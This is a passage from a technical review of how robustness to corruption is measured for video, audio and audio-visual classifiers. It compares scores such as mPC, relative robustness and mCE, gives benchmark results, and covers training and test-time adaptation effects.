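Average relative robustness therefore equals rPC. Average absolute robustness equals 1 − (*A*_clean − mPC)/100, so clean accuracy and mPC determine all the other scores. On the benchmark by Yi and colleagues, SlowFast has a clean accuracy of 69.2% and an mPC of 54.3%, which gives an rPC of 78.5% and an absolute robustness of 0.85.

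For one model on one dataset, average relative robustness equals average corrupted accuracy divided by clean accuracy, if both averages use the same weights. This equality fails across datasets. If corruption lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 40% on one dataset and from 20% to 18% on another, its average relative robustness is 0.70, but its average corrupted accuracy divided by its average clean accuracy is 0.58.

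For a single model on one dataset, all these scores rank the corruptions in the same order, because *A*_clean is fixed and each score rises with *A*_{c,s}. Any of them can therefore be used to identify the corruptions the model handles worst. The choice of score can, however, change which of two models ranks higher.

### Scores that use a reference model

The ImageNet-C score works with errors instead of accuracies. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates over the five levels of a corruption and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an image network from 2012:

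$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average corruption error over the 15 corruptions, multiplied by 100. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a deeper network, scores 76.7. SqueezeNet scores 104.4, although its clean error is slightly lower than AlexNet's (41.8% against 43.5%), partly because its corruption error under JPEG compression is 134 on the same scale.

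Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but it also gives more weight to corruptions under which AlexNet makes fewer errors. Suppose the reference model averages 90% errors under one corruption and 60% under another. Reducing a new model's errors by five points lowers its corruption error by 5.6 points in the first case and 8.3 in the second. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline will do, even one that is always wrong. With that baseline, mCE is the average error, or 100 − mPC.

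They also define a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing. By this score, ResNet is slightly less robust than AlexNet, although its errors under corruption are much lower. Relative mCE also becomes unstable when a corruption barely raises the reference model's error. Shuffling frames costs most networks only a few points on Kinetics, so if the reference model lost one point and a new model lost three, the new model would score 300 on that corruption. The main video and audio-visual benchmarks don't use a reference model.

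Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed another score that needs no labels, called flip probability. It uses sequences in which each picture differs very slightly from the one before, and it is the share of pairs of neighbouring pictures on which a model changes its answer. It suits a live video system whose output should not flicker, but it measures only stability, so a model that gives the same answer for every picture gets a perfect score.

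### Identical names for different scores

In studies of natural shift, "relative robustness" usually means something else. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use it for the change in accuracy on a shifted test set when someone modifies a model to make it more robust:

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f),$$

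where *f* is the original model, *f′* the modified one and acc₂ the accuracy on the shifted test set. This is a difference between two models on one test set, whereas the relative robustness of the corruption benchmarks is a ratio between two test sets for one model.

The two senses of relative robustness can give opposite results. Taori and colleagues give the example of a model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. If the second were a modified version of the first, its relative robustness in their sense would be +1 point, but in the corruption sense it would have dropped from 0.94 to 0.84. Taori and colleagues call the first model more robust, which is reasonable if robustness means a small drop, but the second is more accurate on both test sets. Their main measure, effective robustness, compares a model's accuracy under the shift with the accuracy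 expected from its clean accuracy.

A single paper can use "relative robustness" in two ways. In an appendix, Schiappa and colleagues also use the term when comparing networks trained on clean clips with the same networks trained on corrupted ones. Their formula there simplifies to 2 minus the ratio of the clean-trained network's accuracy to the corruption-trained network's. The transformer MViT scores 0.08 after training on spatial corruptions, which means that the clean-trained version was on average 1.92 times as accurate, not that MViT kept 8% of its accuracy.

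The name mCE is also ambiguous. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) uses it for a plain average of error rates over 19 corruptions, with no reference model. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both the plain average and the AlexNet-normalized version. Readers need to check the formula before comparing published figures, and *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) helps by collecting the competing definitions.

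### Three cases in which a score misleads

The table shows seven published results. The figures for Wav2CLIP, AudioCLIP and CAV-MAE are mean average precision at level 5, and the others are top-1 accuracy, the share of clips for which the model's first choice is correct.

| Model | Test | Clean | Corrupted | Absolute robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet-18, trained on fog | 40 Kinetics classes, 12 corruptions | 41.6 | 41.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
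| 3D ResNet-18, trained on clean clips | same | 78.9 | 65.8 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| R3D, trained from scratch | HMDB51-P, Gaussian noise | about 26 | about 10 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| R3D, pretrained on Kinetics | same | about 58 | about 21 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Wav2CLIP | AudioSet-2C | 3.1 | 1.7 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| AudioCLIP | same | 29.0 | 12.1 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| CAV-MAE | same | 49.9 | 32.0 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

The first pair comes from the experiment in which Yi and colleagues trained the same small network on different corruptions. The network trained on fog has an rPC of 100.5%, so it looks perfectly robust, while the network trained on clean clips has an rPC of 83.4%. But the fog-trained network classifies only 41.6% of clean clips correctly. The clean-trained network is 37 points more accurate on clean clips and 24 points more accurate under corruption, so it would be the better choice for any mixture of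 clean and corrupted clips in which the benchmark's corruptions are equally common.

An rPC above 100% means the model did slightly better on corrupted clips than on clean ones, perhaps because it was trained only on foggy clips and the average includes fog. Its absolute robustness is also slightly above 1. *AVROBUSTBENCH* describes both scores as bounded between 0 and 1, which holds only if corruption never improves performance. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2020) warns that an untrained network with random outputs would have a ratio of 1.

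The second pair shows the main weakness of absolute robustness. Schiappa and colleagues give no clean accuracy in their table of scores for HMDB51-P, but the two scores are enough to recover it. Solving the definitions gives

$$A_{\text{clean}} = \frac{100\,(1-a)}{1-r}, \qquad A_{\text{corrupted}} = r\,A_{\text{clean}}.$$

The R3D network trained from scratch has an absolute robustness of 0.84 and a relative robustness of 0.38. Under noise it lost 16 points, or 62% of its clean accuracy, so its accuracy fell from about 26% (16/0.62) to about 10%. The pretrained network lost 37 points, or 64%, so it fell from about 58% to about 21%. It was twice as accurate under noise as the network trained from scratch, but its absolute robustness was lower, at 0.63.

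A model with low clean accuracy can lose only a few points under corruption, so its absolute robustness stays high. The network without Kinetics pretraining has a clean accuracy of 26%, so it would score 0.74 even if it got every noisy clip wrong, still above the pretrained network's 0.63. Relative robustness is less misleading here, but the two networks nearly tie (0.38 against 0.36) despite a twofold difference in accuracy.

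The same formula can reveal errors in published tables. For JPEG compression, the scores of the R3D network trained from scratch are 0.89 and 0.97, which imply a clean accuracy of about 367%, so at least one of them is wrong. *RobustFormer* also reports both scores for UCF101-P without clean accuracies. Its scores for RF-A, one version of its network, imply a clean accuracy of 56% under Gaussian noise, 79% under changing rotation and 38% under constant rotation. A model has only one clean accuracy on a given test, so these scores cannot all be right. Rounding cannot explain gaps of this size, but it makes the formula useless when both scores are close to 1. For example, 0.97 and 0.96 fit any clean accuracy from about 56% to 100%.

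Wav2CLIP has an absolute robustness of 0.98, the highest of any model that *AVROBUSTBENCH* tested on AudioSet. It classifies clips by matching them with written class names and was not trained on AudioSet's labels. Its mean average precision is only 3.14% on clean clips, so corruption could lower it by at most 3.14 percentage points. On corrupted clips it is 1.74%. Relative robustness corrects the comparison with CAV-MAE, which scores 0.64 to Wav2CLIP's 0.55, but it still ranks Wav2CLIP above AudioCLIP, whose mean average precision on corrupted clips is about seven times as high.

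### Mean average precision for clips with several labels

AudioSet clips can have more than one correct label, so researchers use mean average precision (mAP) there instead of top-1 accuracy. To compute it for the class "siren", they sort all test clips by the model's score for "siren", from highest to lowest. At each clip that contains a siren, they note what share of the clips up to that point contain one, then average these shares. The mean over all classes is the mAP.

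Suppose two of five clips contain a siren. If the model ranks them first and third, the precision at those ranks is 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is the mean of the two, 0.83. If noise pushes them down to second and fifth, the precision at those ranks is 1/2 and 2/5, and the average precision falls to 0.45.

The switch to mAP changes the score expected from guessing. Ranking clips at random gives an average precision close to the share of clips that contain the class. With 2.7 labels per clip and 527 classes, that share averages about 0.5%, so Wav2CLIP's 1.74% is only a little better than guessing.

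Absolute robustness is closer to 1 on AudioSet because it divides the loss by 100, while even a strong model has a clean score near 50 mAP. CAV-MAE lost 17.9 points of mAP on AudioSet and 30.0 points of top-1 accuracy on VGGSound. *AVROBUSTBENCH* attributes the smaller loss partly to AudioSet's larger and noisier training data and partly to the measure, since a small change in scores may hardly affect a ranking but can turn a correct first choice into an error. The two losses are in different units, so comparing them can't separate these explanations.

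Because mAP depends only on the order of the clips, it misses some failures that matter in use. If noise halves the siren score of every clip, the order and the mAP stay the same, but an alarm that goes off above a fixed score may never sound. mAP also can't be averaged across conditions the way accuracy can. If half of a system's clips are clean and half noisy, its top-1 accuracy is the average of its accuracies on the two halves. Its mAP can be lower than the average of the two mAPs, because a noisy clip with a siren may rank below a clean clip without one. To estimate mAP for a mixture, a tester has to rank all the clips together.

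### Frame sampling and the number of excerpts

A video model's scores also depend on which frames it receives. Yi and colleagues note that accuracy varies with input length, frame rate and sampling method, and they test on one excerpt of 32 frames. *Temporal Coherent Test-Time Optimization for Robust Video Classification* (Yi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports mPC on the same corrupted Kinetics clips but uses 16 uniformly sampled frames. Uniform sampling splits the video into equal parts and takes one random frame from each, while dense sampling takes neighbouring frames around one point. A uniform sample covers the whole action, so a short fault affects only a few of its frames. The same fault can affect all or none of the frames in a dense sample.

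Scores also depend on how many excerpts of each video are averaged. Schiappa and colleagues use ten on Kinetics, five on UCF101 and HMDB51, and one on SSv2. Averaging over more excerpts usually raises clean accuracy, and it can raise corrupted accuracy more. It partly cancels the mistakes caused by noise that changes from frame to frame, because these differ between excerpts, but it helps less with steady fog, which tends to cause the same mistake in every excerpt. If a model scores 70% on clean clips and 50% under noise with one excerpt, and 75% and 60% with ten, its relative robustness rises from 0.71 to 0.80 although the model has not changed.

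This may help explain why SlowFast lost more accuracy under shot noise in Yi and colleagues' test, which used one excerpt, than in Schiappa and colleagues' test, which used ten. It may also contribute to the larger losses that Schiappa and colleagues found on SSv2.

Using ten excerpts per video helps some models more than others. SlowFast's input spans about two seconds, so ten excerpts show it different parts of a ten-second clip. Timesformer's frames are more widely spaced and span 8.5 seconds, so its ten excerpts can start only about five frames apart and contain almost the same pictures. Because the number of excerpts affects a comparison between the two, the test should also include a run with one excerpt per video, or with the number that the deployed system will use.

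### What to report

A reader can work out any of the scores above from a report that contains:

- clean accuracy under the same protocol as the corrupted tests, with the number of classes, the frames per excerpt, the interval between them and the number of excerpts
- the accuracy for every corruption at every level, in a supplementary file if the table is too long
- mPC or another average, with the weight of each corruption and level
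- an uncertainty range for clean accuracy, for the average and for the difference between models

Relative and absolute robustness can accompany these numbers but should not replace them. Neither is suitable for choosing between models with very different clean accuracies.

Papers should state the weights behind a mean score, because even "equal weights" is ambiguous. On the benchmarks by Schiappa and colleagues, it can mean equal weight for each corruption type or for each family of types. For SlowFast on SSv2, the mean relative robustness is 0.49 when weighted equally by type and 0.51 when weighted equally by family. The published mean is 0.58, which matches neither, so readers can't tell what it averages.

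Weighting corruptions equally can also count the same strength or weakness several times. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, say that two corruptions overlap when networks that resist one tend to resist the other. If four kinds of pixel noise overlap strongly, a model that handles noise well earns credit four times. If a model was trained on a corruption or a similar one, the results should also include an average without that family of corruptions. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* gives a second average that omits the four noise types because its models train on random pixel changes.

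### Uncertainty over source videos

A corrupted test set contains many versions of the same recordings, so treating its clips as independent can understate the margin of error. The 1.6 million clips of Kinetics400-P are 90 versions of the same 17,963 videos. Treating them as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.08 percentage points for an accuracy near 50%. If a model tends to get all versions of a video right or all wrong, the margin is closer to 0.7 points.

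Cutting long videos into clips has the same effect. Schiappa and colleagues also collected UCF101-DS, a set of 4,708 real clips from 536 videos that differ from UCF101 in ways such as lighting or viewpoint. The margin of error is about 1.4 points if each clip counts as a separate sample, and about 4.2 points if each video does. The right figure is probably between the two, since Schiappa and colleagues confirmed that models give different answers for different clips of a long video.

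One of these videos shows a haircut and supplies 76 clips, and another shows a high jump and supplies 31. MViT classified 46 of these 107 clips correctly, and ResNet50 got 27 right. These two videos alone give MViT a lead of 0.4 points in accuracy on the whole dataset.

A method called the bootstrap handles both problems if it resamples videos instead of clips:

1. Draw source videos at random with replacement until the sample has as many videos as the original test set.
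2. Include every clip of each drawn video, in its clean and all its corrupted versions. If a video was drawn twice, count it twice.
3. Compute clean accuracy, mPC and any other score for both models on this sample, and the difference between the models.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Using the same draws for both models makes the difference between their scores more precise than either score alone, because a hard video usually lowers both. In datasets such as UCF101, clips often share a source video, so the builder needs a list of which clips belong together. In audio tests that mix a few noise recordings into thousands of clips, the recordings should be resampled as well.

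The resulting range covers only variation from the choice of test material. Retraining the same network from a different random starting point can also change its scores, so a small difference between two training methods means little unless each method has been run several times.

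## What the benchmarks have found

### Transformers and convolutional networks

In 2021 Yi and colleagues published the first large comparison of video networks under corruption. They trained every network on clean clips. Their main table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of eight networks. Seven are convolutional, which means they build up an answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels and frames. The eighth, Timesformer, is a transformer. It cuts the frames into patches and lets each patch use information directly from distant ones, including patches in other frames.

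| Network | Mini Kinetics, clean | Mini Kinetics-C, mPC | Mini SSV2, clean | Mini SSV2-C, mPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet-18 | 66.2 | 53.3 | 53.0 | 40.8 |
| 3D ResNet-50 | 73.0 | 59.2 | 57.4 | 44.1 |
| I3D | 70.5 | 57.7 | 58.5 | 46.1 |
| S3D | 69.4 | 56.9 | 58.2 | 45.3 |
| SlowFast | 69.2 | 54.3 | 48.7 | 36.2 |
| X3D | 62.6 | 48.6 | 49.9 | 39.3 |
| TAM | 66.9 | 50.8 | 61.8 | 45.7 |
| Timesformer | 82.2 | 71.4 | 60.5 | 49.7 |

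The last column is the mean of the 12 published accuracies. The mPC printed in the paper is 1.4 to 2.5 points higher for six of the eight networks, so either the accuracies or the mPC figures must be wrong.

On Kinetics, Timesformer beats 3D ResNet-50, the best convolutional network, by 9.2 points on clean clips and 12.2 points on corrupted ones, so most of its lead exists before any corruption. On SSv2, it leads I3D by only 3.6 points under corruption, and half of that lead comes from rain, where Timesformer scores 52.2% and I3D scores 30.5%.

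In 2023 Schiappa and colleagues tested six networks on all of Kinetics and again found the transformers more robust. Under Gaussian noise, Timesformer kept 75% of its clean accuracy and a second transformer, MViT, kept 87%, while the four convolutional networks kept 36% to 49%. All six had similar clean accuracy, roughly 72% to 80%, so these percentages can be compared. On SSv2, Timesformer did best under camera movement and disturbed frame order, but the small convolutional network X3D kept more of its accuracy under noise (67% against 59%) and compression (78% against 73%).

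### Losses from temporal corruptions

Most temporal corruptions reduce accuracy only slightly on Kinetics and more on SSv2. When Yi and colleagues lowered the frame rate, 3D ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 73.0% to 71.9% on Kinetics and from 57.4% to 47.3% on SSv2. Packet loss, which they also class as temporal, lowered the same network's accuracy by about 7 points on both datasets, so it seems to act more like damage to the picture than to the order of events.

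The clearest contrast comes from changes to frame order, which reduced accuracy much more on SSv2 than on Kinetics. In tests by Schiappa and colleagues, I3D, SlowFast and X3D kept 93% to 96% of their clean accuracy on Kinetics but 48% to 61% on SSv2. Timesformer kept 96% on Kinetics and 78% on SSv2. Part of the SSv2 loss comes from reversed clips whose labels no longer fit. Without those clips, SlowFast kept 55%, I3D 59%, X3D 70% and Timesformer 87%, so most of the loss remains.

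The difference comes mainly from the datasets, so Kinetics is a poor choice for comparing how networks handle disturbed order. The six networks' scores on this test lie within four percentage points of each other on Kinetics, whereas the scores of the four networks tested on SSv2 spread over 30 points.

Noise also does more harm on SSv2 than on Kinetics, although it does not change the order of frames. Under Gaussian noise, SlowFast kept 36% of its clean accuracy on Kinetics and 12% on SSv2. It labelled a large share of the noisy SSv2 clips "Showing something next to something", perhaps because flickering grain hides small hand movements and makes the scene look still.

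### How much of the lead comes from pretraining

Timesformer normally starts from weights learnt on ImageNet photographs, but the 2021 study does not state which of its networks were pretrained this way. Its results therefore cannot separate the effect of a network's design from that of pretraining. Schiappa and colleagues tested pretraining by training five networks on UCF101 twice, once from random weights and once from weights learnt on Kinetics. In the table, the share of accuracy kept is the mean of their five corruption families, and the clean accuracies are estimates calculated from the absolute and relative robustness scores.

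| Network | Clean accuracy, random start | Clean accuracy, pretrained | Share kept, random start | Share kept, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3D | about 60% | about 83% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| I3D | about 59% | about 78% | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| SlowFast | about 72% | about 85% | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| X3D | about 59% | about 82% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| MViT (transformer) | about 68% | about 95% | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Pretraining made all five networks more accurate on clean clips, but only the transformer, MViT, kept a clearly larger share of its accuracy under corruption. Without pretraining, MViT was no more robust than X3D. Under compression, pretraining lowered the share of accuracy that every network kept, for example from 0.86 to 0.65 for R3D.

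Pretraining on other data is probably not essential, though. MViT kept 91% on Kinetics, more than any other network tested there, and it is normally trained on that dataset from random weights. Kinetics has about 240,000 training clips and UCF101 has fewer than 10,000, so transformers may need a lot of video, either in pretraining or in the main training.

More recent evidence suggests that the method of pretraining matters too. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* compared transformers of equal size. The V-JEPA models learn by predicting hidden parts of a video as abstract features, VideoMAEv2 by predicting the missing pixels, and VideoPrism partly by matching videos with text. The researchers froze each model and trained only a small classifier on top. These are the results on first-person cooking clips, averaged over six corruptions:

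| Model | Clean | Strongest level | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 79.2% | 62.9% | 0.79 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 74.7% | 56.6% | 0.76 |
| V-JEPA 1 | 64.3% | 48.9% | 0.76 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 54.0% | 37.0% | 0.69 |
| VideoPrism | 34.1% | 14.9% | 0.44 |

V-JEPA 1 was trained on about a tenth as much video as V-JEPA 2 and kept the same share, so the amount of training data does not explain the ranking. The models also differ in input resolution and clip length, and VideoPrism might do much better if its weights were fine-tuned for the task.

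VideoPrism's results also show that measuring the stability of internal features is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. Its features for clean and corrupted clips had a cosine similarity of 0.994, where 1 means the same direction. This was the highest of the five models, but VideoPrism lost a larger share of its accuracy than any of the others.

*RobustFormer* tries to build robustness into the network's design with a wavelet transform, which separates coarse structure from fine detail. It then averages or discards the detail, where much of the noise lies. This helped on corrupted photographs, where the best versions had a mean corruption error of 55.3, against 58.8 for a comparable transformer without wavelets. On corrupted UCF101 clips, *RobustFormer* kept 74% to 80% of its accuracy under noise, depending on the version, while the ordinary video transformer VideoMAE kept 81%. The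 paper also overstates its advantage over older networks, because the scores it lists for R3D, I3D, SlowFast, X3D and MViT are for models trained from scratch. The pretrained MViT kept 87% under noise, more than any version of *RobustFormer*.

### Whether larger models are more robust

Yi and colleagues (2021) concluded that a network's robustness grows with its capacity and the amount of computation it uses, but Schiappa and colleagues (2023) concluded that more parameters do not necessarily make a network more robust.

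Much of the disagreement over model size comes from what the studies compared. When Yi and colleagues enlarged 3D ResNet-18 to 3D ResNet-50, accuracy on corrupted Kinetics clips rose by 5.9 points and clean accuracy by 6.8, so the share of clean accuracy kept under corruption hardly changed (80.5% and 81.1%). On SSv2 the share was about 77% for both. Schiappa and colleagues compared different designs and looked mainly at this share. X3D, with 3.8 million parameters, kept 80% on Kinetics, as much as R3D with 32.5 million, and MViT with 36.6 million kept more than Timesformer with 122 million. Both results fit the explanation that a larger version of the same network is more accurate on clean and corrupted clips, but differences between designs can easily outweigh size.

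The studies disagree about X3D on Kinetics, where it had the lowest accuracy in the 2021 tests. Yi and colleagues trained nearly all their networks with the same settings and measured a clean accuracy of 62.6% for X3D. Schiappa and colleagues used publicly released weights and ten excerpts per video, and their scores imply a clean accuracy of about 76%. The shared training settings probably suited X3D badly.

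Video-language models also lose accuracy on corrupted clips. *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?* tested how well they answered questions about clips with simulated weather, poor lighting, obstructions and camera shake. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL lost 35% of its accuracy, falling from 51% to 33%, while the 72-billion version lost 21%, falling from 57% to 45%. But losses also varied among models of similar size, from 20% to 35% for those with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The strongest model tested, Gemini 3 Pro, fell from 62% to 55%. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

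Li and colleagues found that larger versions of the speech model Whisper were more robust for detecting fake speech, though with diminishing returns. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested models that process both images and text on corrupted pictures, and reports that robustness did not follow parameter count.

### Training on corrupted clips

The second disagreement is about a common remedy, adding corrupted clips to the training data. Yi and colleagues trained 3D ResNet-18 on Kinetics clips with added Gaussian noise at two strengths. These are the accuracies in per cent:

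| Training clips | Clean | mPC | Shot noise | Rain | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 66.2 | 53.3 | 47.7 | 45.8 | 40.5 | 43.0 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 63.6 | 50.1 | 61.9 | 50.6 | 28.7 | 28.2 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.2 | 57.8 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 46.6 | 14.0 | 16.9 |

Training on noise raised accuracy on shot noise and rain and lowered it on the other ten corruptions, most of all on fog and contrast. Yi and colleagues suspect that fresh noise in each frame disturbs motion information, but that does not explain why accuracy fell so much more on fog and contrast. A more likely reason is that a network trained on noise learns to ignore faint differences between pixels, and foggy or low-contrast pictures have only faint differences.

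In an experiment that trained twelve networks on one corruption each, nine had a lower mean performance under corruption (mPC) than the network trained on clean clips. The largest improvement was 0.8 points. On average, a network gained 6.2 points on the corruption it had trained on and lost 6.4 on each of the others. Much of the loss came from the networks trained on fog and low contrast, but the remaining networks still lost about 2.8 points on each corruption they had not trained on.

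Gains from training on one corruption carried over to closely related ones. Training on bit errors raised accuracy under packet loss from 72.0% to 75.1%, more than training on packet loss itself did. Training on either of the two H.265 compression modes also improved accuracy on the other.

Schiappa and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about training on corrupted video, at least for convolutional networks. They trained a convolutional network, ResNet50, and a transformer, MViT, on several kinds of corrupted UCF101 clips. The ResNet50 became more robust after training on spatial corruptions or on frames blended with fractal images (PixMix), but less robust after training on a mixture of spatial and temporal corruptions. The MViT gained little.

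The choice of test corruptions probably explains much of the disagreement. Schiappa and colleagues' spatial training set contained speckle noise, Gaussian noise and rotation, and their test set contained shot noise, impulse noise, constant rotation and shifted frames. The first three test corruptions closely resemble ones in the training set, whereas Yi and colleagues also tested their noise-trained network on fog, contrast and motion blur. Both of Schiappa and colleagues' networks also started from Kinetics weights and were trained on several corruptions, which may have contributed.

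Some newer results seem to show that training on certain corruptions can also help with others. *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?* introduces ROVA, a training method that rewards a model for giving the same answer and similar reasoning on clean and corrupted versions of a video. Before this training, the 13-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 39% under camera shake and 43% under poor lighting. After ROVA training on only weather and obstructions, it scored 53% and 54%.

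Two things weaken this as evidence of general robustness. Training with random masks, which imitate no real fault, already raised the scores to about 45% and 47%, so some of the gain comes from practice on the task or from training on any kind of damage. The software also creates all four styles by multiplying the frame by a mask of values between 0 and 1, so a held-out style is a new pattern of the same operation. The method has not been shown to help against compression or sensor noise, which work differently.

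Li and colleagues report that training fake-speech detectors on corrupted recordings also made them more robust to corruptions absent from training, and that cleaning up the speech before classification helped. For video, *ViRA* (2026) describes recent systems designed to handle corruption while they work on an answer. Robust-TO, for example, ranks frames by reliability and relevance, and Robust-U1 repairs its visual input before reasoning.

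These results suggest that training on a corruption helps with that corruption and closely related ones. Tests of the benefit should therefore include corruptions of a different kind. The results don't show whether such training helps on naturally shifted video.

### Sound alone

Li and colleagues found that a fake-speech detector's accuracy on clean audio is a poor predictor of its performance in noise. Two of their ten detectors, Wave2Vec2BERT and CLAP, scored 99.96% on clean audio. CLAP became noticeably worse with background music at a low signal-to-noise ratio, while Wave2Vec2BERT still performed well at 5 dB under all three kinds of noise. Detectors built on large pretrained speech models generally did better than those designed specifically for the task.

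Most of the detectors handled noise better than changes of pitch or speed, which severely degraded detection even when the speech still sounded good. High-pass filtering, which removes low frequencies, hurt more than low-pass filtering. This suggests that the detectors rely more on low frequencies, although Li and colleagues interpret it as a sign that they rely on high ones.

Audio-language models, which answer questions about recordings in words, can tolerate a lot of noise. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) added white noise at signal-to-noise ratios from 20 to −20 dB. Audio Flamingo 3 and a Qwen2.5 model kept their accuracy down to 0 dB but lost much of it at lower ratios. At −20 dB, where the noise has a hundred times the power of the recording, Qwen's written reasoning indicated on some tasks that it could hear nothing, while Audio Flamingo 3 still gave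 reasons based on sounds that were not there. Accuracy scores alone would not show this difference, which matters to users who rely on the explanations.

Measured robustness depends strongly on the model and the metric. *AudioTrust* (2025) tested nine models and found the Gemini series consistently robust, while some others ranked differently depending on the type of disturbance and the metric. *AHELM* (2025) measured transcription errors on difficult speech. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 4% of the words wrong, while three versions of GPT-4o Audio had error rates of 45% to 82%. A system that transcribed the speech with a separate program before passing it to GPT-4o had an error rate of about 5%. *AHELM* ranks robustness by these error rates without subtracting errors on clean speech, so the ranking reflects general transcription ability as well as resistance to noise.

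*AudioJudge* (2025) used GPT-4o Audio to compare spoken answers and found that 73% to 93% of the model's verdicts, depending on the type of verdict, stayed the same with noise at 1 dB. Like flip probability, this measures how stable the verdicts are, not whether they are correct.

### Sound and picture together

*AVROBUSTBENCH* makes it possible to compare the effect of damaging one stream with that of damaging both. CAV-MAE, a network that combines the two, had these average accuracies at level 5:

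| Test set | Both clean | Video corrupted | Audio corrupted | Both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGSound-2C | 65.5% | 56.0% | 50.5% | 35.5% |
| Kinetics-2C | 88.1% | 75.5% | 81.0% | 58.2% |

On VGGSound-2C, the model lost 9.5 points with corrupted video, 15.0 with corrupted audio and 30.0 with both. The combined loss is 5.5 points larger than the sum of the separate losses, and on Kinetics-2C the difference is about 10 points. When only one stream is corrupted, the intact one makes up for part of the damage, so tests that corrupt one stream at a time probably underestimate the loss in a storm or a crowd, which can degrade both.

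Models with almost the same clean accuracy can differ widely under corruption. UAVM scored 65.8% on clean VGGSound clips, slightly more than CAV-MAE, but only 27.4% when both streams were corrupted. *AVROBUSTBENCH* attributes the drop to UAVM's design, which processes sound and picture without exchanging information between them. On Kinetics-2C, EquiAV was two points behind CAV-MAE on clean clips but more than five points ahead under corruption.

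ImageBind matches clips with written class names instead of learning the dataset's labels. It has 1.2 billion parameters, about six times as many as CAV-MAE, but it kept 36% of its clean accuracy on VGGSound-2C, compared with 54% for CAV-MAE.

### When test-time adaptation makes things worse

Adapting CAV-MAE to the corrupted clips raised its accuracy in some cases and greatly lowered it in others. *AVROBUSTBENCH* tested seven adaptation methods at corruption level 5 with small batches of 16 clips. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

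| Method | VGGSound-2C | Kinetics-2C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 35.5 | 58.2 |
| TENT | 19.1 | 58.3 |
| RPL | 22.3 | 59.2 |
| SAR | 26.1 | 43.6 |
| SuMi | 35.6 | 60.9 |
| READ | 38.7 | 62.3 |
| EATA | 43.0 | 61.2 |
| AV2C | 44.1 | 62.3 |

TENT adjusts the network's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal signals, so that its predictions become more confident. It has no labels to learn from, so it minimises the entropy of the predicted probabilities *p*ₖ over the classes *k*,

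$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

which is lowest when the model puts all its probability on one class. If that class is usually wrong, the update reinforces the error, and each batch starts from the weights that the previous one left behind.

The results for single corruptions fit this explanation. On VGGSound-2C, CAV-MAE's accuracy started below 35% under eight of the 15 corruptions, and TENT reduced all eight to less than 11%. Under Gaussian noise, accuracy fell from 20.4% to 1.0%. The model lost only a point or two where it started near 50%, as under spatter, wind and interference. Under frost, however, accuracy fell from 46.8% to 7.3%. On Kinetics-2C, where the model's accuracy was at least 45% under nearly every corruption, TENT did not lower average accuracy.

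TENT's losses also depended on which stream was corrupted. On VGGSound, it lowered accuracy from 56.0% without adaptation to 55.6% when only the video was corrupted, and from 50.5% to 28.9% when only the audio was.

EATA also minimises entropy but gives less weight to uncertain clips, which removes much of the risk. AV2C, the method that *AVROBUSTBENCH* proposes, uses the same idea and updates the layers that combine sound and picture. Its accuracy on VGGSound-2C is 5.3 points higher than READ's but only 1.1 points higher than EATA's, and it ties with READ on Kinetics-2C. Even with AV2C, the model remains 21 points below its clean accuracy on VGGSound.

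## Testing whether corruption scores predict natural shift

The large studies that compare models' corruption scores with their accuracy under natural shift use photographs. The studies on video and audio are much smaller.

### Three meanings of "predict"

A corruption benchmark could predict performance under natural shift in three ways. A model could have the same accuracy on corrupted and naturally shifted data, several models could rank in the same order on both, or a training method could improve accuracy on both by the same amount. A benchmark can succeed in one of these ways and fail in another.

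In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) tested ten classifiers on real blurry photographs and on the four synthetic blurs of ImageNet-C. They collected 1,000 real photographs from 100 classes by searching Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry". The table gives the error rates, in per cent, for six of the classifiers, all versions of ResNet-50. AugMix blends several altered copies of each training picture. DeepAugment passes training pictures through an image-processing network with deliberately distorted weights.

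| Training | Synthetic blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65 | 58.7 |
| Adversarial examples | 74 | 71.6 |
| Speckle noise | 62 | 56.9 |
| AugMix | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 51.7 |

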